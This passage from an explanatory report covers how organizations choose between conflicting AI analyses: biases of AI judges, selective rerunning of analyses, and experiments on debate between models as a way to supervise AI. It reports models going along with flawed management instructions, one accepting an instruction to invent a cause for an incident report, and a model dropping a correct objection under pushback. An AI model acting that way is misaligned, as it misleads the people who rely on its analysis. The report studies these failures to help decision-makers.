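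If C's model drops its objection to the price cut when a manager pushes back, the managers learn something about how the model responds to pushback but very little about whether its objection was right. They would learn more by giving the model the counter-argument in a new conversation, without its earlier answer, or by checking the disputed fact outside the conversation.

### How AI judges choose

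An organization could ask another model to pick the best analysis. AI judges read everything and don't get tired, but presentation sways them too.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) reports an audit of eight AI judges, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and four from the Chinese company MiniMax. The researchers swapped the order of the answers in 419 deliberately difficult pairs to see whether the verdict changed. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%. The researchers also padded answers with harmless filler to measure the judges' bias toward length, which was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

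More accurate judges were less biased, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts. But they still showed some bias, and the newest MiniMax model had the highest rate in its family. The audit tested bias on only one set of questions and two families of models, so other judges may be more or less biased.

The order of documents may matter more when they are longer. Suttle and Lillis gave 20 model set-ups two opposing legal arguments in each case, then swapped the order. The winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for the worst set-up, a small GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning. Three set-ups significantly favored the side they read first and five favored the second, so a team can't correct for the bias with a simple rule like "discount the first argument".

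Some of these changes may be random. With no arguments to read, Gemini gave its more common answer to each case about 92% of the time. If that rate is the same for every case, two runs on the same case would disagree this often:

2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 15%

Gemini's 11% could therefore come from rerunning alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more consistent, at 97%, so its reruns should disagree at most 6% of the time. Swapping the order changed its decision in 18% of trials, so order seems to have a real effect on Claude. A team can separate the effect of order from variation between reruns by running each order more than once.

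The advocate's skill also affected the decisions. Four models wrote the arguments and were randomly assigned sides, so a judge that considered only the case would have favored each model about half the time. The stronger writer won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. With one judge, the strongest writer, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, more than 90% of the time.

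Substance explains part of this. When GPT-4o received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, it beat a version of itself without the summary before all four judges tested, though usually by a small margin. But substance may not explain all of it. Two law graduates also compared the arguments, and both preferred GPT-5.1's, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last, whereas the AI judges did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their preferences are a weak standard.

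AI judges differ in whether they prefer more material. All four Qwen3 set-ups favored the side that made more arguments, but Gemini 3 Pro favored the side that made fewer. A team that assumes every AI judge prefers more material could correct its own judge in the wrong direction.

Models may also favor writing like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own writing. If the retailer uses the model that wrote A to judge between A and C, the model may favor A for reasons unrelated to the quality of the analysis.

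### Removing the presentation

A team can remove some of these influences before anyone reads the analyses. Researchers have tested parts of several remedies, but none of the experiments above examined whether a remedy helps managers pick the correct analysis when several conflict.

*Changing the order* has the best evidence for AI judges, and it discards nothing. Shuffling once isn't enough, because the judge may still favor whichever analysis happens to come first. The team should get a verdict in both orders and see whether it changes. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time on average and its verdict changes with the order on 15% of questions. On those questions it is right in exactly one of the two orders, which contributes 7.5 points to the 85. The other 77.5 points come from the 85% of questions where it gives the same verdict twice:

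77.5 ÷ 85 ≈ 91% right

A verdict that stays the same when the analyses are presented in a different order deserves more trust than the judge's average suggests, while one that changes is no more reliable than a coin flip. Three analyses can be presented in six orders, and having an AI judge try them all takes little computing. Human managers can't forget an analysis they have already read, but half of them could start with analysis C.

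Requiring *equal length* takes away a real advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to about the length and speed of a debater's messages. Its average reply fell from 294 words to 55, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its effect on opinions fell from about 14 points to 10, and it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the results don't show how much a word limit alone would do for written reports, where speed doesn't matter.

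The team should shorten the long analyses rather than lengthen the short one, since asking C's model for a dozen pages would mostly produce filler. But the section on risks might be the most useful part of A's analysis, and a model told to cut its report to a page may well drop the caveats and keep the recommendation. The team should also keep the full versions for reference.

A standard template could put every analysis under the same headings in plain language, but the evidence on plain language is discouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation of it, written in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations were similar in length.

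The wording made no significant difference to how accurate people were. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only a prediction, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. With only 40 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect of wording, but the results suggest that having an explanation at all matters more than its tone. Randazzo and colleagues advise users to ask models for neutral, academic answers, but these results give little reason to expect that advice alone to help much.

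The headings may be more useful than the plain language. A line for "measure used" would immediately show the difference between units and revenue, and a line for "events near the trial stores" would show that only C mentions the closed rival. But if the template has no place for competitors, C's best argument could disappear. Plain language can also remove information about uncertainty, because "almost certainly" and "on balance" may both become "we recommend", so the template should include a probability from each model.

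Hiding the author stops managers from favoring a brand they like. Bailey and colleagues found that describing advisers as high or low in quality can influence people. But labels don't always work as a warning. In the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice, and it swayed them as much as it swayed those who weren't told. Hiding the name may not work on an AI judge that can recognize its own style.

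Hiding which model wrote an analysis also hides that model's track record, which the managers need before they decide. A colleague who isn't judging can keep a list of which model wrote each analysis. The managers assess each analysis without names, write down their view, and only then see the models' records.

*Listing the claims with their sources* makes an analysis easier to check, but a long list of claims is also what persuaded people in the political experiments. The list helps only if someone opens the sources. A manager who checks three claims at random has about a 65% chance of finding a false one if 30% are false, and a 41% chance if 16% are. Software could check more claims. In the 2025 experiments, the AI model's accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, but those claims were about public affairs, not one company's stores.

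A list also separates claims from the reasoning that connects them. Every factual claim in A could be true and pass the check, including the 12% rise in coffee sales, and A could still be wrong to recommend extending the cut. To catch that error, the list would need to include the step from units sold to the recommendation, and a manager would have to judge that step without a source to look up.

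## How people choose between conflicting AI advisers

In most of the persuasion experiments, each person heard only one side, but the retailer's managers can see that two analyses support the price cut and one opposes it. They may also have had a view before reading the analyses, and they can order a fourth if they dislike the first three.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba ran the closest test of this situation. In their experiment, described earlier, people made predictions before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The 348 participants across two studies predicted income, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again.

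The advisers were decision trees, which sort cases by simple tests on facts such as age or working hours, and GPT-4o only put their reasons into words. Since every adviser was 70% accurate and their explanations shared a style, the experiment isolates how people react to the advisers' votes. It is a weaker guide to how people would react to three long reports.

People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on two of the tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

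People got less out of the panels than they could have. In the dating task, the typical participant with three advisers was slightly less accurate than each of those advisers alone. When a person's first answer differed from the panel's majority, their final answer was right only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the task and panel size.

The table shows what people with five advisers did when they initially disagreed with the majority. Each cell gives the rates for income, reoffending and dating, in that order.

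| Vote | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99%, 68%, 63% | 20%, 58%, 44% |
| 4–1 | 80%, 35%, 43% | 51%, 50%, 62% |
| 3–2 | 31%, 22%, 24% | 68%, 84%, 67% |

Unanimity made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, people who had started with the right answer gave it up four times out of five when all five advisers were wrong. On all three tasks, people with three advisers also resisted wrong advice less when the advisers were unanimous. The advisers were decision trees that had learned from the same 500 past cases, so they could easily all be wrong at once.

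Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even one dissenter eases the pressure to conform, and they recommend showing people minority views. Their figures support the conclusion better than the recommendation. On reoffending, a dissenter cut the rate at which people followed a correct majority from 68% to 35% but made them no better at resisting a wrong one. On income, resistance to wrong majorities rose from 20% to 51%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A dissenter seems to make people follow the majority less in general, which helps only when the majority is wrong.

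Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement after a 3–2 split to hesitation and confusion. In the income task, confidence did fall from 3.79 to 3.17 after such splits. But people also had little to gain from following the majority. If the advisers' errors were independent, a 3–2 majority would be right 70% of the time, only six percentage points more often than people were on their own, and close votes tend to occur on harder cases.

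A 2–1 split has the same one-vote margin as a 3–2 split, but with 2–1 splits people's accuracy did improve on all three tasks. People also switched to a 2–1 majority more readily than to a 3–2 majority. On the income task, they switched in 44% of disagreements with a 2–1 majority, compared with 30% for a 3–2 majority. Two out of three may look like a bigger lead than three out of five. The retailer's managers, who have a 2–1 split, could easily give the majority more weight than a one-vote lead justifies.

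In the second study, 88 new participants saw three advisers with names, photographs and a conversational tone. One participant wrote that an adviser named William "felt a bit pushy". On average, though, people were no more likely to follow these advisers than the plain ones, and no more accurate.

### Asking for a second opinion

Managers often read one analysis and then check it against another. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on second opinions, with 428, 516 and 336 participants. People decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some participants also saw the answers of another person, whom the researchers had chosen for agreeing with the AI often, about half the time or seldom.

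Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. With the peers who agreed most often, people followed wrong AI answers about 12 percentage points less often, but they also rejected right ones about 6 points more often. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the reviews, the smaller effect applied to more of them:

0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6 points

The actual difference in accuracy was not significant. If the two effects stayed the same size, a second opinion would make people more accurate when their AI is right less than 66% of the time, and less accurate when it is right more often than that.

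The second opinions were also poor. Lu and colleagues report how often each group of peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, which is enough to work out the rest:

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Were right | AI was right when they disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 57% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 74% |

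The AI was right 75% of the time overall, so disagreement from the last two groups was almost no evidence that it had made a mistake. People still followed the AI less, but they could not tell how good the peers were, just as a manager who asks an unfamiliar model for a second opinion cannot tell how good that model is.

In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model. The opinions were the same human answers as before, and the label made no significant difference to how people used them. This gives some reason to apply the results to two conflicting AI analyses, although a real second model would make different mistakes from the human peers. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer.

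In the third experiment, people could click a button whenever they wanted to see a second opinion. Most never clicked it. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

Results were more hopeful for the 31 people who asked at least once and whose peers usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who could not ask. Those who asked followed wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was also not significantly different, at 73% against 69%. When peers usually disagreed with the AI, under-reliance rose even among those who had asked.

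Thirty-one pairs are too few to rule out a modest rise in under-reliance, and people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways that matching does not account for. People asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%), but that gap could be chance, so it is at best weak evidence that people know when they need help.

Most of these participants also can't have read the reviews properly. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. The results therefore come from people who relied on advice because they hadn't read the material, which may be true of some managers but not of those who study the sales data.

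### Seeing the parts of one recommendation

A system can also show people the separate assessments behind a single recommendation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the study cited earlier for its comparison of sparser and richer interfaces, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications and from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones.

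Showing people the assessments of the photographs and the specifications changed almost nothing when the two conflicted, although the researchers had expected people to treat a conflict as a warning. When the assessments agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%).

That agreement was uninformative because the researchers had selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement would probably be somewhat informative in ordinary use, but both assessments came from the same model, so they could contain the same mistake. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, a study of human advice about the calories in food, similarly proposes that people misplace their confidence because they undervalue independent opinions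 that conflict and trust agreement between opinions that aren't independent.

Lu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their film-review task, disagreement reduced reliance on the AI, and agreement never increased it. One possible reason is that the AI had already weighed the photographs against the specifications in its combined verdict on a car, so people could assume it had dealt with any conflict. Nobody had done this weighing for the film reviews. If this explanation is right, managers may pay more attention to a disagreement when the software leaves it unresolved than when the software gives a single recommendation.

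People in the car study also overrode the AI too often. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Even with the richest interface, they were right 66.9% of the time, while always following the AI would have made them right 75% of the time. The retailer's managers can't simply follow the AI, since their analyses disagree, but the figures are a reason not to assume that human judgement will separate good advice from bad.

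### Holding on to one's own estimate

Older research on human advisers helps explain what people do when they receive several estimates. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, asked students to estimate the dates of 24 historical events. The students then saw two, four or eight other students' estimates and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy.

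The advice made participants substantially more accurate, but they could have gained more. They gave weight to estimates close to their own and largely ignored distant ones, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call *egocentric trimming*. Ignoring outliers can be a good strategy, but people should identify outliers by their distance from the group's consensus, not from their own estimate.

Suppose a manager expects the coffee price cut to add $20,000 a year to profit, and four analyses predict $30,000, $90,000, $100,000 and $110,000. Dropping the two figures furthest from the manager's own leaves 20, 30 and 90, which average about $47,000. Dropping the two furthest from the middle of the group leaves 90, 100 and 110, which average $100,000. (The group can be wrong too, if the three high analyses left out the same cost.)

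A lone dissenting analysis is also at a disadvantage because people discount an extreme opinion when they see only a few opinions, as Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice*. If the retailer's managers already favor the cut, analysis C is far from both their own view and the other two analyses.

Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people also often chose one estimate when averaging would have been more accurate. In their model, whether choosing or averaging is better depends on how likely the person is to identify the more accurate source, how much more accurate it is, and how much the two sources share errors.

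Choosing well is harder than it looks. Take two analyses that are equally accurate on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that are as likely to be high as low. Measured in standard deviations, the closer estimate is off by 0.467 on average, the further one by 1.128 and the average of the two by 0.564. If q is the chance of picking the closer one, choosing matches averaging when:

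0.467q + 1.128(1 − q) = 0.564, so q = 85%

A manager who picks the closer of two estimates 75% of the time would still do better by averaging them. But when both estimates are too high or both are too low, picking the closer one more than half the time is enough to beat averaging. A manager who knows that both analyses left out the same cost should correct them before choosing or averaging.

These experiments gave people only numbers, whereas an AI analysis comes with reasons. Managers could well discount an analysis that is far from their own view even after reading its reasons. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested whether egocentric weighting occurs because people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, and found that this did not adequately account for the effect. If it had, a written analysis might be expected to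 reduce the problem.

### Running the analysis until the answer is welcome

So far, the people choosing had no reason to prefer one answer. Managers often do, and a manager who wants approval for a plan can keep running the analysis until one run supports it. Suppose the plan is bad and each run has a 20% chance of supporting it. The chance that at least one of n independent runs does so is 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

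| Runs | Chance that at least one supports the plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

It takes five runs on average to get a favorable analysis. Each run cost about $3.50 in Gao and Xiao's experiment, so five would cost about $17.50.

Even an honest manager may naturally suspect a mistake in an unwelcome analysis and run it again, but accept a welcome one without question. A single rerun after bad news raises the chance of a favorable answer from 20% to 36%. Lu and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this danger of second opinions on request, because the participants had no reason to care whether a film review was positive.

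A board that sees only the favorable report learns very little from it. Suppose that each run supports a good plan 70% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and that the board starts with even odds:

- one run, ordered in advance, supports the plan: 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5 to 1 in favor
- the manager shows one favorable report out of up to ten runs: 0.99999 ÷ 0.893, or 1.12 to 1 in favor
- the board sees all ten runs, of which two support the plan: (0.7 ÷ 0.2)² × (0.3 ÷ 0.8)⁸ = 0.005, or about 200 to 1 against

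The same ten runs could therefore be reported to the board as weak support for the plan or as strong evidence against it. The last figure is too extreme for runs of a single model, which may all share a mistake, but a corrected figure would still count against the plan.

A manager can also influence the answer through the prompt. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts one of five sets of instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the analyst to search for a method that supported it. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions encouraged this search than when they called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference, so a manager's passing remark probably does less harm than a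 request for supporting evidence.

The AI auditor caught some of this, rejecting 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions. But among the analyses that passed, the conclusions still depended on the instructions and the model. The main effect of such an audit on a manager looking for support is that the manager has to run more analyses. If 57% of runs fail, each report that passes takes 2.3 runs on average. A reader who receives one sound analysis can't tell from the report how many others the manager discarded.

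Some models go along with a flawed plan without any encouragement. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models three business scenarios, each with a flawed instruction from management:

| Instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" | accepted | accepted | accepted | objected |
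| Move half of bottle customers to tubes and keep bottle sales at 100% | noted the problem but complied | objected | accepted | objected |
| Invent a cause for an incident report | objected | objected | accepted | objected |

The study used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so it can't show how often any of these models accepts a bad instruction. The second instruction is also achievable in principle, though the researchers call it mathematically impossible. Bottle sales could hold steady if the remaining customers bought more or new ones arrived, so GPT-5.1's attempt to rework the goal may have been reasonable.

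The table still shows two bad ways to choose. A majority vote would have accepted the target of 100 users by three to one, even though the only useful analysis was the one that objected. A manager attached to any of the three instructions could also have found a model that accepted it, and a manager who always chose the most agreeable analysis would keep choosing the model least likely to point out a mistake.

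### What a team can settle beforehand

When people record their own view before reading an AI analysis, their organization can check whether the analysis changed their minds. None of these experiments shows whether recording a view first also leads to better choices. Tsuchiya and Baba had every participant record a first answer, and Lu and colleagues had no one do so, so neither study compared people who did with people who didn't.

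Yaniv et al. (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion give other people's opinions too little weight, and so gain less from them. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining the estimates of others.

A team can keep the record and avoid some of the drawbacks by having the managers write down their estimates and a colleague who has not made one combine them with the analyses. If the estimates are numbers, a spreadsheet can combine them, counting each manager's estimate once, like any other.

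It may help even more to write down what would change the decision. The retailer's managers could note in advance that a 10% price cut raises revenue only if volume rises by more than 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). They will then be less easily impressed by a 12% rise that depends on five unusual stores. Writing this down takes five minutes, though no experiment described here has tested whether it helps.

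*Fixing the number of runs and the decision rule* directly addresses the selection of favorable runs. If the team orders ten runs and requires at least six to support the plan, a bad plan with a 20% chance of support in each run passes 0.6% of the time, compared with 89% when one favorable run is enough. The rule should also cover how to handle a tie and which faults justify discarding a run. Whoever checks for faults should do so without seeing the run's conclusion, or the team could find faults only in the analyses it dislikes.

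The team should settle the wording of the question at the same time, because rewording it after seeing the answers would again let the team select the answer it prefers. In another part of their study, Ozturk Birim and colleagues had management experts clear up the ambiguities in 30 business scenarios. Claude then rated Gemini's recommendations 4.53 out of 5 for respecting the constraints, up from 3.15. Its rating of how practical the advice seemed did not change significantly, so a manager could not have noticed the problem from that.

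A fixed rule does not protect against errors that the runs share. If the model tends to make a mistake that gives the bad plan a 60% chance of being recommended in each run, the six-out-of-ten rule approves it 63% of the time. The rule can also stop a team from using something it learns along the way. If the retailer discovers halfway through that the rival store has closed, it should correct the data and redo all the runs, not only the ones it disliked.

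Keeping every run costs almost nothing and lets someone else see how many analyses the team ordered and what share supported the plan. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the whole spread of results and publishing the exact prompts. For a company, this means saving the prompt, model, settings and output of every run, including those that failed. The board doesn't need to read them all, and Tsuchiya and Baba's results give little reason to think doing so would improve its choice. A count of the answers, with the best analysis on each side, would be enough to show when a favorable report was only one of ten.

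A log doesn't include runs made outside the logged system. A manager can try several wordings at home on a personal account, find one that makes the AI support the plan, and then order the official ten runs with that wording. This would be harder if a colleague with no stake in the plan wrote the prompt.

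## Debate between models before a judge

If the retailer's managers fix the number of runs in advance, they can't just pick the answer they like, but they still won't know whether C is right about the coffee. They could hold a *debate*, in which two models defend opposing answers and criticize each other's case, and a judge reads the exchange and decides.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate between models in the 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*. They wanted a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their premise was that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, though they left open whether people could follow the arguments.

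### The procedure and its comparison

Most experiments use a version of these steps:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and assign one answer to each debater.
2. The judge gives an answer and a confidence level before reading anything.
3. The debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, so neither can reply to the other yet.
4. Each debater reads the other's argument and writes a reply, usually until both have had three turns.
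5. The judge reads the whole exchange and answers again.

A debater with the wrong answer has to make a false claim or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The opponent can point to that step, and the judge can check it without checking the whole analysis. Suppose a model argues for extending the price cut because coffee sales rose 12%. Its opponent could reply that the five stores near the closed rival produced more than half of the rise. A manager could check that with a phone call and a spreadsheet.

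Debate can fail in several ways. The judge may lack the expertise to recognize a flawed argument. The debater with the wrong answer may raise objections faster than the other can answer them. If both debaters make the same mistake, neither will point it out.

People might also answer more accurately after a debate just because they have read something about the subject. Researchers therefore compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question the model. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right on 50% of questions.

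In the first successful experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy in this setup. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters, and people judging their debates were right up to 88% of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages that the judge could not otherwise read. The retailer's case falls between these two setups, since its managers could read the sales data but probably haven't.

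### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. The questions covered ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. The debater with the true answer pointed out that Concorde had carried paying passengers. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

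In the main experiment, 92 people each judged one debate, and the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Another 80 people questioned a consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. People's confidence rose more with consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than with debate, from 58 to 68.

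Each question had two possible answers, so the starting accuracy of 41.3% was worse than guessing. Nearly half of the 92 people held a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and only 20% of that group began with the right answer. Such a low start made improvement easier, since accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had ignored the debate and flipped a coin. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, because 92 coin flips would land at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

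People were more likely to switch if they had started with the wrong answer. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer gave it up. If switching were unrelated to which answer was right, a split this favorable would happen only about 1% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether debate beat consultancy. A significant change in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The final scores were 53 out of 92 and 39 out of 80, and a simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.24. Comparing the changes in score instead gives about 0.03, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

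*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more judgements and a clearer difference. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants ran on GPT-4o and could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The ten-point gap in final accuracy was statistically significant.

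The published percentages from both studies are detailed enough to work out who changed their minds:

| Study and procedure | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
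| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either study. It did better because fewer people gave up a right answer. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent, so a judge who was right at first hears only reasons to change. A manager who reads only one of the conflicting analyses before deciding is in much the same position.

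Consultancy also does badly in these experiments because the consultant is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' participants were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. With a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would have done as well as with debate:

0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 ≈ 70%

Judges hearing from a single model that was right 80% of the time would have reached about 75% accuracy, so a company with one reliable model may gain little by having a second model argue against it. But when two equally good models contradict each other, each has at most a 50% chance of being right, so the experiments apply better to that case.

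Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics. The advantage for skeptics was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the groups, so debate may work equally well for both. Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score was worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering "50%" every time.

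Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. They sorted people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes afterwards. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups. Giving more weight to confident voters raised that to 65.3%, the highest figure for any procedure with human judges, but the difference was only two groups. The simple majority did about as well as the jury theorem predicts. People in the experiments that supplied the voters were right 59% of the time after the debate, and three independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 63% of the time.

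Judges' confidence also helped identify which verdicts to trust. Of the people who judged a debate, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Only 28% of judges were that confident, so a team that trusted only those verdicts would have to settle most of its questions some other way.

Group discussion did not improve judges' accuracy. After judging a debate alone, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

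The questions are a weakness of the study. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts check them. They counted as true the debatable general statement that 3D printing has already enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Most of the subjects also have a short factual answer, unlike the price trial.

Presentation can still sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. When one side used rhetoric, such as needless jargon, designed to exploit a bias, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards that side on average, whether it was right or wrong.

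### AI models as judges

A company could hand the debate to another model, which would be cheaper than asking its managers to read it. Carro and colleagues tried this with the same questions:

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
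| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably learned the answers in training, while the human judges knew much less. A debate could therefore do little to improve the models' judgments and could make them worse.

The researchers also told AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject, so that about half would start out wrong. Debate then helped some models but not others. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. Because the researchers told the judges both to hold a belief and to revise it if the debate gave good enough reasons, these results may show how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how it weighs evidence.

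*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), gives a more useful account of when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, one model proposes an answer to a coding problem or a logic puzzle and argues for it. A second model, the critic, can agree or disagree and explains why, so it doesn't have to attack a correct answer. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison procedure, the judge hears only from the proposer.

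The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized both right and wrong answers, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. A simpler prompt cut one of these gains to seven points. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

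Debate helped only where two conditions held:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Where the two were equally good, the judge had nothing to gain from the critic.
- The judge checked what the critic said. One judge that didn't benefit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer. With a full debate to read, it did so in only 31% and mostly summarized what the critic had said.

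The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the study can't show which matters more. The models that benefited were also the stronger ones. A judge can also test a computer program by working through an example, but can't check a forecast of coffee profits that way.

One critique, with no replies from either side, helped as much as the full debate, and the judge gave the same verdict either way 94% to 99% of the time. On the coding problems, a second proposer arguing for its own answer did not substitute for a critic. A team could therefore ask for one independent critique of each analysis and skip the rest.

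A company should first check that its critic is good enough. If it keeps a file of old questions with known answers, it can have the critic and the judge separately grade a set of proposed answers to them. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, the critique probably isn't worth paying for.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy in Carro and colleagues' tests. When seven judges running on a mix of models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. The judges on the mixed panels also had varied invented personalities, such as a particular religion or political party, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain. Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus cut accuracy from 49% to 44%.

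In the panels of Claude copies, judges tended to give in to the majority. After the debate, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In mixed panels of three, lone judges corrected a wrong answer more often (26%) than they abandoned a right one (19%).

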